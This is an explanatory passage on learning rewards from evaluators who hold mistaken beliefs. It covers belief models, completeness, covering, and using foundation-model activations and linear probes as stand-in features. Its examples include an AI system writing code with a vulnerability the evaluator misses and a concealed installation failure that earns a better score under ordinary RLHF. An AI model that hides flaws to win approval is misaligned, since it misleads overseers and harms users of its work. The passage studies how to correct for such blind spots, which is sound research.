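The Bayesian human is the special case in which the features are the states of the environment and the strength of a state is its discounted number of visits. Then $\Lambda$ is the return map $\Gamma$, and $V$ contains every reward function on states. The believed strengths are the discounted numbers of visits the human expects, so $\mathbf E = \mathbf B \Gamma$. The formula then gives the ambiguity $\Gamma(\text{null}(\mathbf B\Gamma))$, as in the earlier theorem.

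In the three-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a mean $\lambda$ of 0.5, the log "occ" leads to believed strengths of 0.56 for $a$, 0.44 for $b$ and 0.75 for $c$. The human needs only these three numbers to score the log, so someone who arrived at them by a rule of thumb would give the same feedback as someone who worked through all the probabilities.

### When the believed features are enough

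A belief model is *complete* if its ambiguity contains only zero. This is certain if the believed feature vectors span the true ones, meaning that every $\mathbf f(\vec s)$ is a weighted sum of vectors $\mathbf e(\vec o)$. The return of a trajectory is then the same weighted sum of scores:

$$\mathbf f(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec o} c_{\vec o}\, \mathbf e(\vec o) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec o} c_{\vec o} \times \text{score}(\vec o)$$

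If $V$ contains every reward function, the span condition is also necessary for the model to be complete. When some $\mathbf f(\vec s)$ lies outside the span, there is a reward function that is zero on every believed vector but not on $\mathbf f(\vec s)$, and adding it changes the return without changing any score. If $V$ is smaller, it may not contain that reward function, and the model can be complete even when the span condition fails.

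Lang and Forré illustrate completeness with an evaluator who scores four children's stories, from which the learner recovers rewards of −2, 2, 1 and −1 for four features. The calculation works like this with invented features and strengths:

| Story | Cruelty | Kindness | Humour | Hard words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
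| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Adding the rows for A, B and C and subtracting the row for D leaves one unit of hard words and a score of −1, so hard words have reward −1. Story A then gives −2 for cruelty, B gives 2 for kindness and C gives 1 for humour.

The table lists the strengths the evaluator believes are correct. Suppose they skimmed story A and missed half of the cruelty, giving it a strength of 1 when the true strength is 2. The learner has both numbers, so it corrects the mistake without anyone rereading the story. It values the story at 2 × (−2) − 1 = −5, although the evaluator scored it at −3.

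Comparisons carry less information than scores, and here they miss an important change in the rewards. Adding (−2, −2, −2, 4) to the rewards raises all four scores by 2, so every comparison stays the same. But the rewards become −4, 0, −1 and 3, so hard words now have the highest reward. In the earlier theorem, a constant shift in the scores was harmless because it shifted every return by the same constant. Lang and Forré restore this guarantee for models they call *balanced*, in which the strengths add up to the same total for every trajectory and every observation. Discounted state visits have this property, but the story features do not, either in the table or in Lang and Forré's own example. Adding a fifth story with none of the features would fix the problem in the table. Its score would stay at 0 while the others rose by 2, so comparisons with it would reveal the shift.

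### A vulnerability nobody noticed

In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an AI system writes code with a security vulnerability that the evaluator does not detect. Suppose the features are working code (reward 3) and a vulnerability (reward −10). A program that works but is vulnerable has feature strengths (1, 1), so its true return is −7. The evaluator believes the strengths are (1, 0) and scores the program at 3.

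If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, every believed vector has a 0 as its second entry. The null space of $\mathbf E$ then contains all vectors $(0, t)$, so the return of every vulnerable program could be anything.

One more example removes the ambiguity. If the evaluator spots the vulnerability in another working program, the believed strengths are (1, 1) and the score is −7. The learner infers that a vulnerability reduces a program's return by 10, and it lowers its estimate for every vulnerable program, including those the evaluator approved. This works because the programs share a feature. If their returns were unrelated, the learner could infer nothing about the other programs from one caught vulnerability.

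The learner must know which programs are vulnerable and which vulnerabilities the evaluator noticed. Suppose it has only the evaluator's scores for the approved program and a safe, working one, and wrongly assumes the evaluator saw the vulnerability in the approved program. Both programs score 3, so the learner concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter.

### What prior knowledge about rewards can do

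The ambiguity also shrinks if the learner can exclude some reward functions in advance. Lang and Forré show this with a 2×2 grid that contains a hand and a button. Of the three belief models they compare, the two that use the grid's symmetry leave no ambiguity, and the third leaves some.

A simplified version shows why symmetry helps. Each episode is a single arrangement of the hand and the button. Both can be in any of the four cells, so there are 16 arrangements. The human sees only the left column. If an object is not there, they think it is equally likely to be in either cell on the right.

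Suppose the human cares only about how the hand and button are placed relative to each other, with reward 4 for the same cell, 1 for neighbouring cells and 0 for diagonal cells. They give these scores:

| What the human sees | What they believe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and button in the same cell | Same cell | 4 |
| Hand and button in neighbouring cells | Neighbouring | 1 |
| Only one of the two | Neighbouring or diagonal, even odds | 0.5 |
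| Neither | Same cell or neighbouring, even odds | 2.5 |

The three models describe the same human:

- **Three features, one for each relative placement.** The first two rows give the rewards for the same cell and for neighbouring cells, and the third row gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 for diagonal cells. The believed vectors span all three dimensions, so the model is complete.
- **Sixteen features, with symmetric rewards only.** Every arrangement has its own reward, but $V$ requires equal rewards for arrangements that a rotation or reflection of the grid turns into each other. This again leaves three unknowns, so the model is complete even though the believed vectors do not span all 16 dimensions.
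- **Sixteen features, with any rewards.** The human can distinguish only nine views, so the ambiguity has 16 − 9 = 7 dimensions. For example, if the hand is at the top left and the button is out of sight, reward can move between the button's two possible positions without changing the score.

Restricting the learner to symmetric models helps only if the true reward function is symmetric. If the human cares about pressing the button only in the left column, the symmetric models cannot fit the score of 0 for an empty view, so the learner can tell that the restriction is wrong. But if the true reward function differs from a symmetric one only along one of the seven hidden dimensions, the symmetric models fit every score perfectly and still give the wrong returns.

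### Covering

The learner needs the human's features, which nobody can list with confidence. Lang and Forré therefore ask when another belief model can take the place of the true one. Let hats mark the parts of this stand-in. It *covers* the true model if, for every $R$ in $V$, some $\hat R$ in $\hat V$ satisfies

$$\hat\Lambda \hat R = \Lambda R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{\mathbf E} \hat R = \mathbf E R$$

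A single reward function in the stand-in must therefore reproduce both the returns and the feedback. The features can be completely different.

According to their Theorem 3.2, a learner that uses a complete covering model recovers the true return function without having to find the human's own features or rewards. Covering guarantees that some admissible $\hat R$ has the right scores and the right returns. If the learner finds another admissible function, $\hat R_2$, with the same scores, the difference between the two lies in both $\hat V$ and the null space of $\hat{\mathbf E}$. Since the model is complete, $\hat\Lambda$ sends this difference to zero, so $\hat R_2$ gives the right returns too.

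Ordinary RLHF treats the human's score as the return of the trajectory, which amounts to a belief model with $\hat\Lambda = \hat{\mathbf E}$, so it does not cover a human who is mistaken. In the installation example, with a suspicion of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, a concealed failure has a return of −5, but the human gives its log a score of −2. No reward function can produce both numbers under this model.

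One way to establish covering is to translate between the features of the two models. Suppose a single matrix $\mathbf T$ turns the stand-in's strengths into the human's, for true and believed strengths alike:

$$\mathbf f(\vec s) = \mathbf T\, \hat{\mathbf f}(\vec s), \qquad \mathbf e(\vec o) = \mathbf T\, \hat{\mathbf e}(\vec o)$$

Then the reward function $\hat R = \mathbf T^{\mathsf T} R$ gives the same returns and scores in the stand-in as $R$ does in the true model, so the stand-in covers the true model if every such $\hat R$ is admissible. Lang and Forré treat such translations as *morphisms*, structure-preserving maps between belief models. In the grid, $\mathbf T$ sums the strengths of the arrangements that share a relative placement, so both 16-feature models cover the 3-feature one.

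Only one of those two can recover the returns, though. A larger $\hat V$ makes covering easier but also allows more reward functions that give the same scores, a trade-off that Lang and Forré discuss. A covering model must represent any change in $R$ that alters a return without altering any score, so its ambiguity always includes the ambiguity of the true model. If no evaluator ever recognises a certain kind of vulnerability, we cannot use any covering model to infer how much it harms them, however rich the model's features are.

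### Using foundation models as a stand-in

*Foundation models* are large models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Their internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing an input, encode a great many features that people care about. Lang and Forré propose to use these activations as the stand-in's feature strengths. In outline:

1. Give a foundation model the full trajectory and record its activations as $\hat{\mathbf f}(\vec s)$.
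2. Adapt the model to mimic the evaluator's beliefs, give it what the evaluator saw, and record its activations as $\hat{\mathbf e}(\vec o)$.
3. Fit a linear reward function to the human's feedback, using the activations from step 2 as input.
4. Apply that reward function to the activations from step 1.

Ordinary reward models skip step 2. With that step, if the evaluator missed a vulnerability, the adapted model should miss it too, so the reward function would not learn to reward vulnerabilities.

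Zolnouri and Cayci give a reason to base rewards on beliefs instead of raw observations. A reward model whose only input is the current observation has to treat two histories alike if they end with the same observation, even when the earlier parts imply different hidden states. For the same reason, the adapted model in step 2 should take as input everything the evaluator saw during the episode, not just the last frame.

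The proposal depends on a linear translation $\mathbf T$ from activations to the human's features. If the translation were nonlinear, a linear reward on the human's features might not correspond to any linear reward on the activations, and the covering argument would fail.

### Are activations linear enough?

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict some property of the input. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reviews many studies that used probes to find that syntax, factual knowledge and sentiment are approximately linear in the activations of language models.

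The accuracy of such probes varies with the data. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tested probes for detecting text that a source document did not support. With activations from the 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2, the probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 on news summaries, but only 0.70 on a set of synthetic contradictions. With activations from the 27-billion-parameter version, they reached 0.84 on the contradictions.

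Transfer to new kinds of input is a bigger problem. Levinstein and Herrmann, as discussed in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), found that probes for truth can fail on inputs as basic as negated statements. Such a probe may have learned a feature that only correlated with truth in its training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier probes for strategic deception as strong in several settings but not yet robust.

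This matters because Lang and Forré's method learns the reward from activations that represent what people believed, then applies it to activations that represent what happened. The method provably works if the linear translation is exact and the stand-in is complete. If the translation is only approximate, there is no guarantee that the method works in the cases where belief and reality differ most, which are the cases it is meant for.

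A good probe score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe only has to separate two groups, while a return depends on the strength of each feature. Suppose a model's activation along a "vulnerability" direction is 1 for a program with one vulnerability and 1.7 for a program with three. A probe can separate safe programs from vulnerable ones perfectly. But if the evaluator's feedback on programs with one vulnerability sets the reward at −10 per unit of activation, a program with three gets −17 instead of −30.

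The answer may depend on which internal quantities researchers read. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compares ordinary activations with *centroids*, which describe the mapping that a part of the network applies to an input. Probes on one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 learned to tell likely from unlikely text, and those built on centroids generalised better when tested on whether statements were true. So a failure with ordinary activations would not rule out the proposal, but researchers would still need to find a suitable space.

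### Do they cover the human's features without adding too many?

Large models probably represent most of what an evaluator notices about a program or a conversation, but completeness is harder to achieve. If a model has 4,096 activations and the true vectors $\hat{\mathbf f}(\vec s)$ span all 4,096 dimensions, the learner needs feedback on at least 4,096 observations with linearly independent believed vectors, unless it restricts $\hat V$. With fewer, many reward functions fit the feedback equally well, and the optimizer's defaults determine which one is learned, as may have happened in the installation experiment.

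Selecting a smaller set of features would reduce the amount of feedback needed, but it may discard something the human cares about. A model with too many features can fit the human's scores perfectly and still have the wrong returns. So can a model that lacks a feature the human cares about, if the remaining features are enough to explain the scores.

### Can a model make the same mistakes as a person?

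The adapted model must be wrong about the same things as the evaluator. A more capable model can therefore simulate the evaluator less accurately, because it may detect a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. The learner then receives a program marked as vulnerable with a good score, and infers that vulnerabilities are acceptable.

Most work on simulating people with language models does not aim to reproduce a particular evaluator's errors. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains models on scores and written critiques from a judge, which may rate whether the behaviour is believable, consistent with what the simulated person knows, or in line with social norms. A model could score well by behaving like some plausible person, without making the same errors as the human whose feedback is used to learn the reward.

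Imitating the evaluator's answers would not be enough either, because the method uses activations. Some research reviewed in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* found that models can represent whether a statement is true even while generating the wrong answer. The activations of a model trained to answer like a mistaken evaluator might therefore still represent the vulnerability. Step 2 would then record the truth instead of the evaluator's belief.

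Perhaps one could read the evaluator's belief from a different part of the activations. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained linear probes on the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video and text, and found that many heads accurately encoded what a protagonist believed. But the covering argument needs the same $\mathbf T$ for beliefs and for reality. If "the program is vulnerable" and "the evaluator thinks the program is vulnerable" lie along unrelated directions, a reward learned on the second direction gives no information about the first.

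Withholding information avoids part of this problem. If the evaluator saw only a log, the adapted model can be given the log and nothing else. It still has to guess the hidden facts as the evaluator would, which depends on what the evaluator expects of the AI. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that priming people with different beliefs about an agent's capabilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. In their synthetic experiments, the trained policy usually performed best when the simulated beliefs were closest to a theoretical ideal. A model given the log but not the evaluator's expectations would miss this influence. Withholding information also doesn't help when the evaluator saw everything but misunderstood it.

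A less ambitious approach models how reliable people's judgements are. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for pairs, to account for annotators' knowledge and judgement. This is easier to add to existing methods than a simulated belief. But if the adjustment only lowers $\beta$ for hard questions, it cannot correct for an evaluator who consistently prefers the worse option, because the Boltzmann rule makes the option with the higher return more likely to be chosen for every positive $\beta$.

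Lang and Forré call their proposal preliminary and suggest experiments, but they ran none. The studies of probes and simulated people are each relevant to only one of the proposal's premises. A direct test would need two judgements from the same people, one based on what they first saw and one made after they learned what really happened. The learner would fit its reward function to the first judgements and try to predict the second. Liang and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement in their shopping experiment, so such a test is feasible.
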